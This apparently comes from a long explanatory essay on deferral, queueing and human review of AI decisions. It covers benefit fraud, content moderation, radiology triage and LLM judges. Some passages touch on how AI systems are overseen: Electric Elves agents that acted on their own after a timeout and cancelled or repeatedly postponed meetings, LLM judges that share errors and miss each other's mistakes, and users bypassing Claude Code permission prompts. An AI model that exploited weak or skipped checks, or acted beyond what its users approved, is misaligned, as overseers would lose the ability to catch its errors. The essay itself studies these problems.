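Waits grow so quickly because claims arrive in bunches and reviewers can't store up their idle hours. At 454 claims a month the team is idle 9 percent of the time, which is enough to work off a busy morning fairly soon. At 498 it has almost no slack, so the backlog from one bad week can last for months. (These are long-run averages. A queue this close to capacity can take years to reach them, so an office that was overloaded for only a month would see shorter waits.)

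Each deferral also delays other claims. At around 454 claims a month, deferring one more adds about 7 days of delay across all claims, including less than a day for the deferred claim itself. At around 490 claims a month, it adds about 150 days, including 3 for the deferred claim. If each day of delay costs a claimant 2 euros (an invented figure), the extra deferral costs 14 euros in the first case and 300 in the second, on top of the 20-euro fee.

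A fixed fee per review leaves this out. At 20 euros a review, the office wanted to defer 860 claims a month, more than this team could ever clear. Even at 500, the queue would keep growing because claims arrive at random. Under the bell curves assumed earlier, and with the 2-euro delay cost included, total cost is lowest when the office defers about 457 claims a month. A delay cost ten times as high would reduce that number only to about 380, so a rough estimate of the harm from waiting is enough to keep the office out of the range where delays rise steeply.

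### Content moderation

Social media platforms have far more posts than their reviewers can check. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. In their model, the machine immediately keeps or removes each new post and decides whether to queue it for review. The initial decision to keep or remove the post stands until a reviewer changes it.

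The machine can tell what type a post is, but not whether it is harmful. Suppose half the posts of some type do one unit of harm for every hour they stay up, and the other half do one unit of good. Whether the machine keeps or removes such a post, the expected loss is half a unit an hour. If people would view the post for 100 hours and nobody reviews it, the expected loss is 50. Lykouris and Weng call this the idiosyncrasy loss, because it arises from differences between posts that look alike to the machine. If a reviewer reaches the post after 10 hours, the expected loss is only 5, which they call the delay loss. There is also a classification loss if the machine has misjudged the whole type and so gives the worse verdict.

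The deferral policy determines how long posts wait. Suppose one of these posts arrives every hour and the reviewer clears one every two hours on average. An ideal system that reviewed half the posts instantly would lose an average of 25 per post, compared with 50 for a machine working alone. Sending every post to the reviewer loses at least 33 in the long run, because the queue grows until reviews come too late to matter.

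Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts to review. Lykouris and Weng instead compare the expected loss from leaving a post unreviewed with the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If there were only one type of post and each post lasted 100 hours, their rule would send a post with an expected loss of 50 to review if no more than five were waiting. For a post with an expected loss of 10, the limit would be one. Reviewers next take a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can handle that type.

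The excess loss under this rule provably grows no faster than the square root of the time posts stay in view. If posts last four times as long, the limit on the excess loss roughly doubles, whereas under a fixed threshold the excess loss can quadruple in the worst case. The proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. At the benefit office, where reviewers miss 30 percent of frauds, the rule would set the value of a place in the queue too high.

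A long queue can also stop the machine from learning. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of the text posts and 95 percent of the videos are harmful, but the machine has no data on videos yet. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never reach a video, and the machine leaves every video up. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the machine may be misjudging.

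### A deferral rule that responds to the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* applies similar reasoning to a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to an expert. The cost of deferring is the expert's fee plus the expected extra cost of having one more question in the queue. The system should defer when:

cost of a wrong answer × probability that the answer is wrong > fee + expected cost of the added congestion

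If a wrong answer costs 2, the fee is 0.25 and experts respond immediately, the system should defer any answer that is less than 87.5 percent likely to be right. In simulations with these costs and a charge for waiting, slowing the expert to one question every five rounds lowered the average threshold for deferring to about 27 percent. The share of questions that got a correct answer fell from 99 to 77 percent.

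Another simulation varied the holding cost, the charge per round for each question in the queue. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the average queue from 2.84 questions to 0.23 and the share of questions deferred from 49.6 to 22.9 percent, but accuracy fell from 91.3 to 81.1 percent. The lower accuracy doesn't mean the rule failed, because at the higher cost keeping a question waiting for four rounds is as bad as answering it wrongly. But an institution that set the holding cost too high could lose a lot of accuracy to avoid delays that nobody minded.

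The researchers also compared a version of their method that accounted for the queue with one that ignored it, using questions from medical entrance and professional exams. When the expert answered every question before the next one arrived, the two performed identically. When the expert had only a 20 percent chance of finishing a question in each round, the version that ignored the queue did far worse. Over 50,000 questions, its extra cost equaled about one more wrong answer for every six questions. The experts were simulated and always right, so the comparison isolates the effect of congestion and probably overstates what real experts would add.

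### Moving urgent cases forward

An institution can also reduce the harm from waiting by changing the order in which people read cases. Hospitals use triage software that flags scans with signs of an emergency, such as a stroke, so that radiologists read them first. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration modelled this practice in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). In their model, a radiologist who is reading an ordinary scan stops as soon as a flagged one arrives, reads the flagged scan, and then returns to the ordinary one.

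Suppose a radiologist can read 10 scans an hour and 9 arrive each hour. Without triage, the average time to a result is 60 minutes. Suppose also that 5 percent of patients have the condition, and triage software flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. By the queueing formulas, flagged patients get a result in about 7 minutes and everyone else in about 69. The average over all patients is still 60 minutes, because the radiologist works no faster. Triage helps only because a minute's delay does more harm to some patients than to others.

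Patients with the condition whom the software misses lose the most, because they wait longer than they would have without it. Even so, the average time for all patients with the condition falls from 60 minutes to about 13. If only 5 scans arrived per hour, it would fall from 12 minutes to 7. Thompson and colleagues likewise conclude that triage software is more effective in busy, short-staffed settings. They point out that some radiologists would rather finish the scan they are reading, which would reduce the time saved.

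#### Faster mammograms in San Francisco

In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at a hospital where most patients have public insurance or none. Radiologists there normally read screening mammograms in batches after the women have gone home. The researchers used Mirai, a free AI model that estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to have breast cancer within a year. On one or two days a week, they offered women with scores in roughly the top tenth an immediate reading and, if needed, further imaging the same day. Radiologists still read every mammogram, and Mirai changed only the order, unlike systems that clear normal exams unread.

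Of the 100 women who accepted, 94 had an immediate reading. Their median time to a result was 13 minutes, compared with 192 minutes for high-scoring women on other days. Among those who had further imaging, the median time to complete it was just over an hour, compared with about 36 days.

Reading the mammograms sooner therefore saved about three hours, and nearly all the rest of the saving came from doing the follow-up before the woman left the building. A hospital with enough staff could offer same-day follow-up to everyone without AI. Mirai was used to choose who should get the few same-day places.

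Chung and colleagues found no significant slowdown for women whom Mirai had not flagged. These women waited a median of 166 minutes for a result on days with the fast route and 153 minutes on other days. The hospital did about 31 mammograms a day, so moving three or four women forward would add little to the others' wait. But Mirai did not flag 8 of the 25 cancers that screening found during the study, so the women with those cancers stayed in the ordinary queue.

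The faster route may also have changed the radiologists' decisions. They called back 31 percent of the women on the faster route, compared with 21.5 percent of high-scoring women on other days. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have been readier to ask for more images because they knew the woman was at high risk and was still there. An expected-cost model that shortened the wait but kept the same error rates would leave out this effect.

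The researchers chose the days based on when a coordinator was available, not at random. The largest reductions they report, such as 99.1 percent in the average time to a result, come from comparing 6 women with cancer on the fast route with 10 on other days. The study gives good evidence that the hospital could speed up follow-up, but it was too small and short to show whether doing so saves lives. HealthDay (2026) notes that two of the authors disclosed ties to the company Voio.

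### Asking, waiting and then deciding

A machine that passes a case to a person doesn't have to wait indefinitely for the answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reports this lesson from Electric Elves, a system that gave researchers at the University of Southern California software assistants to reschedule meetings and order lunch. At first, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited until it got a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another, following a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

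Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. The strategy H(5)A, for example, gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent, meaning the software, decide. A strategy can also include a step that buys time at a price, such as telling everyone that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. The expected value of asking and then deciding is the sum of two parts:

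for each possible reply time before the deadline: probability of a reply then × (value of the person's decision − cost of waiting until then)

if no reply comes: probability of no reply × (value of the machine's decision − cost of waiting until the deadline)

Waiting another hour is worthwhile if the chance of a reply in that hour, multiplied by the gain from having the person decide, exceeds the cost of the hour. Suppose a reviewer's decision on a claim is worth 60 euros more than the machine's, and there is a 25 percent chance of a reply each hour, so each hour of waiting has an expected gain of 15 euros. If waiting costs 5 euros an hour and nothing changes, the machine should keep waiting until the reviewer replies. A deadline makes sense only if the hourly cost is about to rise sharply, or if a long silence suggests that the reviewer has gone home.

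Suppose the day's payments go out at noon and missing them would cost the claimant 100 euros. The machine should decide just before noon, unless the office can postpone the payments. If postponing them until four o'clock cost 10 euros, there would be a 68 percent chance of a reply by then, worth 41 euros on average. After subtracting the 10 euros and about 14 euros for the extra waiting, postponing would gain about 17 euros.

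Electric Elves used this approach for more than six months and made thousands of decisions. Scerri and colleagues report that its choices were consistently sensible, but they were judging a system they used themselves. Users could also forbid the software from taking particular actions on its own, which protects against errors in the designers' cost estimates.

Michigan's online fraud questionnaire also had a fixed time limit of 10 days. A designer using Scerri and colleagues' method would have had to weigh the harm from wrongly recording fraud when the time ran out against the drawbacks of waiting longer or trying another address.

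### Waiting before an irreversible decision

Delay is especially valuable when a mistake can't be undone and better information is expected. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing natural land. A developer who leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but can't restore it after building if it turns out to have been worth more untouched. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is a reason to hold back even for a decision-maker who cares only about expected value, not risk.

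Suppose the benefit office is deciding whether to close a case permanently, and there is an 80 percent chance that the claimant is committing fraud. Closing the case now would save 2,000 euros if the claim is fraudulent, but would do 5,000 euros of harm if it is valid, because the claimant would lose their home. Wage records arriving in a month will settle the question, but by then a fraudulent claimant will have received another 300 euros.

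| Choice | If fraudulent (80%) | If valid (20%) | Expected value (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | +2,000 | −5,000 | +600 |
| Never close | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a month, then close only if the records show fraud | +1,700 | 0 | +1,360 |

An office that compared only the first two choices would close the case. Waiting is 760 euros better than closing, because it costs an expected 240 euros in payments to a fraudulent claimant but avoids an expected 1,000 euros of harm to a valid one.

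Waiting would still be worth 860 euros if the records cleared only half of valid claimants and left the rest looking guilty. It would stop being worthwhile if they cleared fewer than 24 percent. If no records were coming, as when a claim sits in a queue while nobody gathers evidence about it, the office would face the same choice a month later with 240 euros less to gain, so it should close the case now or not at all.

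Waiting is also less worthwhile if the office can correct its mistakes. If it could reopen a wrongly closed case as soon as the records arrived, and this kept the claimant's loss below 1,200 euros, closing at once would have the higher expected value. Making decisions easier to reverse can therefore reduce delay as well as harm.

Delay can itself cause harm that can't be undone. A tumour may spread while a scan waits for a reader, and a platform can't take back the views a harmful post has already had. It can restore a post it removed by mistake, so removing a suspicious post until someone has read it may be easier to reverse than leaving it up. But a post about today's news may matter little by the time it is restored tomorrow.

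## Anchoring and correlated errors in human review

A queue changes when a reviewer reads a claim. The models so far have assumed that the reviewer then reads it equally well, whatever the machine has concluded about it. The argument against this assumption runs as follows:

1. Expected-cost models credit a review with the accuracy the reviewer has when working alone.
2. This is right only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's and the reviewer ignores the machine's output.
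3. Usually neither is the case.
4. The models therefore usually misjudge what a review is worth, and mostly put it too high.

Step 1 holds for the benefit office's totals and many simple models, though Sorkin and Woods already allowed for correlated noise in 1985. Step 2 is little more than arithmetic. Step 3 is a claim about human behavior, and much of the evidence comes from experiments with radiologists.

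A reviewer can repeat the machine's mistakes for two reasons. The first is that some cases are hard for both, such as a forged payslip that would fool either. These cases produce correlated errors even if the reviewer never learns the machine's decision. The second is anchoring, in which the machine's output pulls the reviewer's judgment towards it. Errors from either source look the same in an office's records, but hiding the output from the reviewer can prevent only those caused by anchoring.

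### How often both miss the same fraud

Let mₐ be the machine's miss rate, mᵣ the reviewer's, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share of frauds that both miss is:

joint miss rate = mₐ × mᵣ + ρ × √[mₐ × (1 − mₐ) × mᵣ × (1 − mᵣ)]

If the machine misses 20 percent of frauds and the reviewer misses 30 percent, both miss 6 percent when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 13.3 percent when ρ is 0.4. The correlation at these rates can be at most about 0.76, which occurs when the reviewer misses every fraud that the machine misses. Some papers, including *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), leave out the square root and report only the excess over independence, which is 7.3 percentage points when ρ is 0.4.

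The office's machine misses 40 frauds each month. The reviewer would catch 28 of them if the reviewer's errors were independent of the machine's, but only about 13 if the correlation were 0.4. At that correlation, having the reviewer read every claim the machine passed would be the office's cheapest arrangement only if a review cost less than about 1.80 euros, compared with 4.90 euros if the errors were independent.

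Correlated misses can also help. If the office stops a payment only when both the machine and the reviewer flag it, a fraud escapes when either one misses it, so fewer escape when they miss the same ones. Under this rule, the office pays 73 frauds at a correlation of 0.4, compared with 88 if the misses are independent.

Correlation between the machine's and the reviewer's errors increases joint false positives far more than joint misses. At a correlation of 0.4, both wrongly flag 0.71 percent of valid claims, about 24 times the 0.03 percent expected without correlation, while joint misses only double. When each party rarely errs, even a moderate correlation can greatly multiply their joint errors.

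### An anchored reviewer at the benefit office

Suppose the reviewer checks the 454 claims that the machine flags each month, and the office counts claimants' losses as well as its own. An anchored reviewer confirms half of the wrong flags and 90 percent of the right ones. These rates are invented, like the rest of the example. The table compares this reviewer with two reviewers whom the machine's output doesn't influence.

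| Who checks the flagged claims | Wrong flags confirmed | Right flags confirmed | Frauds paid | Valid claims stopped | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with independent errors | 1% | 70% | 88 | 3 | 189,800 |
| Reviewer with errors correlated at 0.4 | 24% | 79% | 73 | 69 | 266,900 |
| Anchored reviewer | 50% | 90% | 56 | 147 | 356,300 |
| Nobody | – | – | 40 | 294 | 550,400 |

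The check reduces the total by about 360,600 euros when errors are independent, but by only 194,100 euros when the reviewer is anchored. Anchoring and correlated errors therefore cut the value of review by 46 percent.

The check still saves far more than the 9,080 euros it costs, but it may no longer be the best option. Under the bell curves assumed earlier, raising the machine's threshold to a fraud probability of 44 percent cut the total to about 251,000 euros without a reviewer. An office that assumed the reviewer was as accurate as when working alone would choose the check instead. With an anchored reviewer, that choice would cost about 105,000 euros a month more than raising the threshold.

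A manager who looked only at the office's own losses would miss the problem and think that anchoring had improved the check. By that measure, the anchored reviewer costs about 135,800 euros a month and the one with independent errors costs 185,400, because the anchored reviewer releases fewer frauds.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. With each one, the radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

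| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Much of the drop is probably anchoring, because the researchers supplied the wrong suggestions themselves rather than using a real machine's mistakes on difficult images. The size of the anchoring effect is less certain, because the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and the gap combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones. The very experienced group also had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against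 applying the percentages directly to practice because the system was simulated.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured anchoring more directly by having the same nine readers look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without the markings and 23 percent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't show that experts are immune, but it suggests that beginners are more easily misled.

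False reassurance can be as harmful as a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was clear. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers. Reviewers may likewise read claims less closely after a machine has passed them.

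*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested 69 physicians and found that they were less accurate on cases the AI got wrong, even when they weren't shown its answer. Part of the overlap between the physicians' errors and the AI's therefore came from the cases themselves, and hiding the machine's output would not remove that part.

### Radiologists who misuse good predictions

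In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a real AI system, in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both. The researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth.

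The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have the condition and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

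Agarwal and colleagues described how the radiologists combined the two sources with this equation:

log odds with the AI = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log odds from own reading

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own reading, and would count only what the AI's evidence added to their own. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50 percent likely, and the AI provides independent evidence with a strength of 9. The radiologist should move to 90 percent, but with these weights would move to only about 64 percent.

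The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. If the prediction is based on a shadow the radiologist has already noticed, it should barely change the radiologist's mind. For about 22 percent of readings, ignoring this overlap would push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and AI assistance did make the radiologists less accurate on those readings.

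Radiologists can give the AI too little weight and still make mistakes by following it. A radiologist who gives it a quarter of the proper weight still shifts their judgment towards the AI's every time, including when it is wrong or repeats what they already know. The two experiments also presented the AI differently. Dratsch and colleagues showed a single suggested rating after ten correct ones, while Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities and taught the radiologists about the system. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave them too little weight.

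Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, pricing a radiologist's reading at 10 dollars. For one lung finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than 100 dollars. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to about half, but they should decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists could correctly combine the prediction with their own evidence, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI. The recommendation to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make in combining evidence, and better training might change it. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that the recommendation may not carry over to generative AI.

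Any one reviewer's results may also be far from the average. In the experiment, 48 percent of radiologists became more accurate with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI tool to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30 to 12 percent over two years, perhaps because radiologists got better at judging the tool or because they checked its findings less. At the office, one reviewer might confirm 10 percent of wrong flags and another 90 percent, so the claimant's outcome would depend heavily on who reviewed the file.

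### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

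When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the three tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues cite from an earlier experiment show this contrast. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

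This finding should concern offices that buy a machine because it outperforms their staff and then have the same staff check it. The average of −0.23 should be interpreted cautiously, though. Choosing the better performer, person or machine, after seeing the results slightly overstates its ability, since luck affects which one comes out ahead. The experiments also varied enormously, and most measured performance without weighing one kind of error against the other.

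*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits from human-AI teams. But a team can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone, and most of the studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### Language models checking each other

An institution could try to avoid anchoring by having a second machine check the first. A language model that isn't given the first machine's answer can't be anchored by it, but the two may still make the same mistakes.

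*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When some models were used to mark the others' answers, they gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

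Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would imply. By the formula for joint misses, if two models with this correlation each err on 8 percent of cases, the second will repeat about 60 percent of the first one's mistakes.

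Adding more checkers helps less than it appears to. Hossain and colleagues use this formula for the number of independent judges that would give as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two different sets of instructions. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which makes the effective number of judges about 3.5. This number describes how precisely the votes measure an average. It doesn't mean that 3.5 judges would vote as accurately as ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that the best single model did better than a panel of nine, because the majority vote diluted its judgment with weaker, redundant ones.

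A checker that makes different mistakes may improve accuracy only slightly if it also makes more of them. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three models from different companies reached 93.3 percent without the weaker models.

A different kind of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

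### Child-welfare workers who overrode faulty scores

The best counter-evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool incorrect data, often zeros, which made some of the scores wrong.

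De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. The outcomes supported these choices, as the county opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores that workers chose to investigate, compared with 15 percent of the others.

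The workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of the calls it labelled mandatory by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction of overestimates outside the highest scores.

After the tool's introduction, the workers investigated 71 percent of the calls that met the criteria for the mandatory label, up from 58 percent, so they had not simply ignored it. Experienced staff can therefore use a score without accepting it blindly, which is an exception to step 3 of the argument.

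The conditions were unusually good for catching the tool's errors, however. The fault had corrupted the tool's inputs, but the workers could still see the correct records and had heard the call, so the tool's errors were largely unrelated to their own. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. The study compared each displayed score with the score the tool should have produced, so it provides much less evidence on whether workers could spot mistakes the tool made with correct data.

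### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against anchoring is for reviewers to record a judgment before they see the machine's output. If the office's reviewer was then no longer anchored but still made errors correlated at 0.4, the monthly total would fall from 356,300 to 266,900 euros, saving about 89,000. Reopening a claim to compare the two verdicts might add 5 euros of the reviewer's time, or about 2,300 euros in all.

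A reviewer who receives only flagged claims knows in advance that the machine flagged each one. To hide this, the office would have to mix in claims that the machine had passed. Adding one for each flagged claim would double the number of reviews and cost another 9,080 euros. That is still small compared with the saving, but a fully booked team would have to leave other work undone, and reviewers would soon learn that half the claims they saw had been flagged.

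Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output also does little good if the reviewer can then revise it badly. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists diagnosed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers based their estimates of radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence partly on this group.

The office could instead keep the first judgment and let a formula combine it with the machine's score. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one. The figure was 85 percent for the AI alone and 88 percent for a formula combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones. The office needs past cases with known outcomes to fit such a formula. Reviewers might also exaggerate their answers if they knew a formula would adjust them.

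Another remedy is to separate the machine's work from the reviewer's. RSNA (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have called for a clear separation of roles in radiology. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, which gives some scans to the AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both. A reviewer who decides a case without seeing the machine's answer can't anchor on it. But the cases that a machine defers may be hard for the reviewer too. If they are, the deferral band narrows, as it did earlier when the reviewer missed half of the deferred frauds.

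Dratsch has suggested showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for the first two is weak, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither displayed confidence nor explanations made a significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-analysed the same studies and found a possible reason: explanations were associated with better joint results when people also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. This compares studies that differed in other ways too, so an experiment would have to confirm it. Feedback is also hard to provide in an office that rarely finds out which of the claims it paid were fraudulent.

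Giving reviewers information that the machine lacks is the only one of these remedies that directly reduces shared errors. A phone call to an employer can expose a forged payslip that looks genuine to everyone who reads it. If the call doubled the cost of a review, calling about all 454 flagged claims would add 9,080 euros a month. Preventing six wrongful stops a month, at 1,600 euros each, would cover that cost.

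Before choosing a remedy, the office should find out how often its reviewers repeat the machine's mistakes. This is fairly easy for wrong flags. If investigators fully examine 100 flagged claims, they will find about 65 valid ones, and the office can count how many of those wrong flags its reviewers had confirmed. Frauds that both the machine and the reviewers missed are much harder to measure, because only about four in every 1,000 claims the machine passed are fraudulent.

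## How reviewers' effort and skill change

By counting how often its reviewers confirm wrong flags, the office learns how they perform under the current arrangement. Most expected-cost models assume the same error rates under every other arrangement. But reviewers may put in less effort once the machine has the final say, judge differently when the mix of cases changes, and lose practice when the machine takes most of the work.

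### Effort and the right to decide

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask when a firm should give the final decision to a person and when to an AI. One of their examples is a hiring manager working with an AI that filters job applicants. Suppose the firm and the manager have different favourites, and some candidates are so unsuitable that leaving the post empty is better than hiring at random. The model then runs as follows:

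1. The firm gives the final say to the manager or to the AI.
2. The manager chooses a level of effort, e, which is the probability of finding out what the candidates are like. The AI finds out with probability E at no extra cost.
3. Whichever party lacks the final say reports what it knows.
4. The deciding party picks its favourite if it is informed (the AI's favourite is the firm's) and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. If neither is informed, the post stays empty.

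Let b be the value to the manager of hiring their own favourite, and β the fraction of b they get if the firm's favourite is hired instead. The manager's expected gain from becoming informed is:

if the AI decides: (1 − E) × b

if the manager decides: (1 − E × β) × b

When the AI decides, the manager's knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing. A manager who has the final say can also use that knowledge to replace the AI's choice, and so works at least as hard as when the AI decides. A more reliable AI reduces the manager's effort under both arrangements.

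In the table, the firm's favourite is worth 100 to the firm and the manager's favourite 90. The other invented inputs are b = 0.8, β = 0.5 and an effort cost of e²/2, so the manager raises e until it equals the gain above. (The figures come directly from the payoffs, because a simplified condition in the 2020 working paper appears to have a ratio upside down.)

| AI's reliability (E) | Manager's effort if the AI decides | Firm's gain | Manager's effort if the manager decides | Firm's gain |
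|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 80% | 72.0 |
| 20% | 64% | 66.1 | 72% | 70.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 68.0 | 60% | 74.0 |
| 80% | 16% | 82.9 | 48% | 84.8 |
| 95% | 4% | 95.2 | 42% | 92.9 |

With the AI that succeeds half the time, a firm that expected the manager's effort to stay at 80 percent would predict a gain of 86 if the AI decides and 82 if the manager does, so it would choose the AI. Once effort adjusts, the gain is 68 if the AI decides and 74 if the manager does, so the manager is the better choice. Letting this AI decide is even worse than having no AI. On these figures, an AI with the final say must be more than 61 percent reliable to be better than no AI, which is why a firm may prefer a less reliable AI, or none, to a mediocre one.

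The firm may also gain from a biased AI. Suppose the AI that succeeds half the time instead recommends a candidate worth 85 to the firm. The manager would get only 0.08 from hiring this candidate, compared with 0.4 from hiring the firm's favourite. If the manager has the final say, they raise their effort from 60 to 76 percent to avoid depending on that recommendation, and the firm's gain rises from 74 to 78.6. Athey and colleagues call this an antagonistic AI. It doesn't help the firm if the AI has the final say, because the manager's effort then makes no difference whenever the AI has a recommendation.

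These results depend on the firm having no other way to motivate the manager. If it could pay for good decisions or test the manager with planted cases, it would have less reason to weaken its AI. The manager must also respond strongly to incentives and want roughly what the firm wants, or their extra effort would do little for the firm. The model also assumes that the manager never quits, which seems optimistic if the firm deliberately chooses an AI that annoys them. The model shows that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

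### Approving an AI agent's requests

Programmers who supervise AI agents must decide many times a day how much effort to put into a check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent.

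A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped checking. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who rejects those 10 and 20 others approves 97 percent, and so does a careless user who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. The rate also leaves out requests that users have stopped receiving. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

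Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't automatically approve everything. But a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, and the difference in rejection rates between the two could reflect that as much as closer attention.

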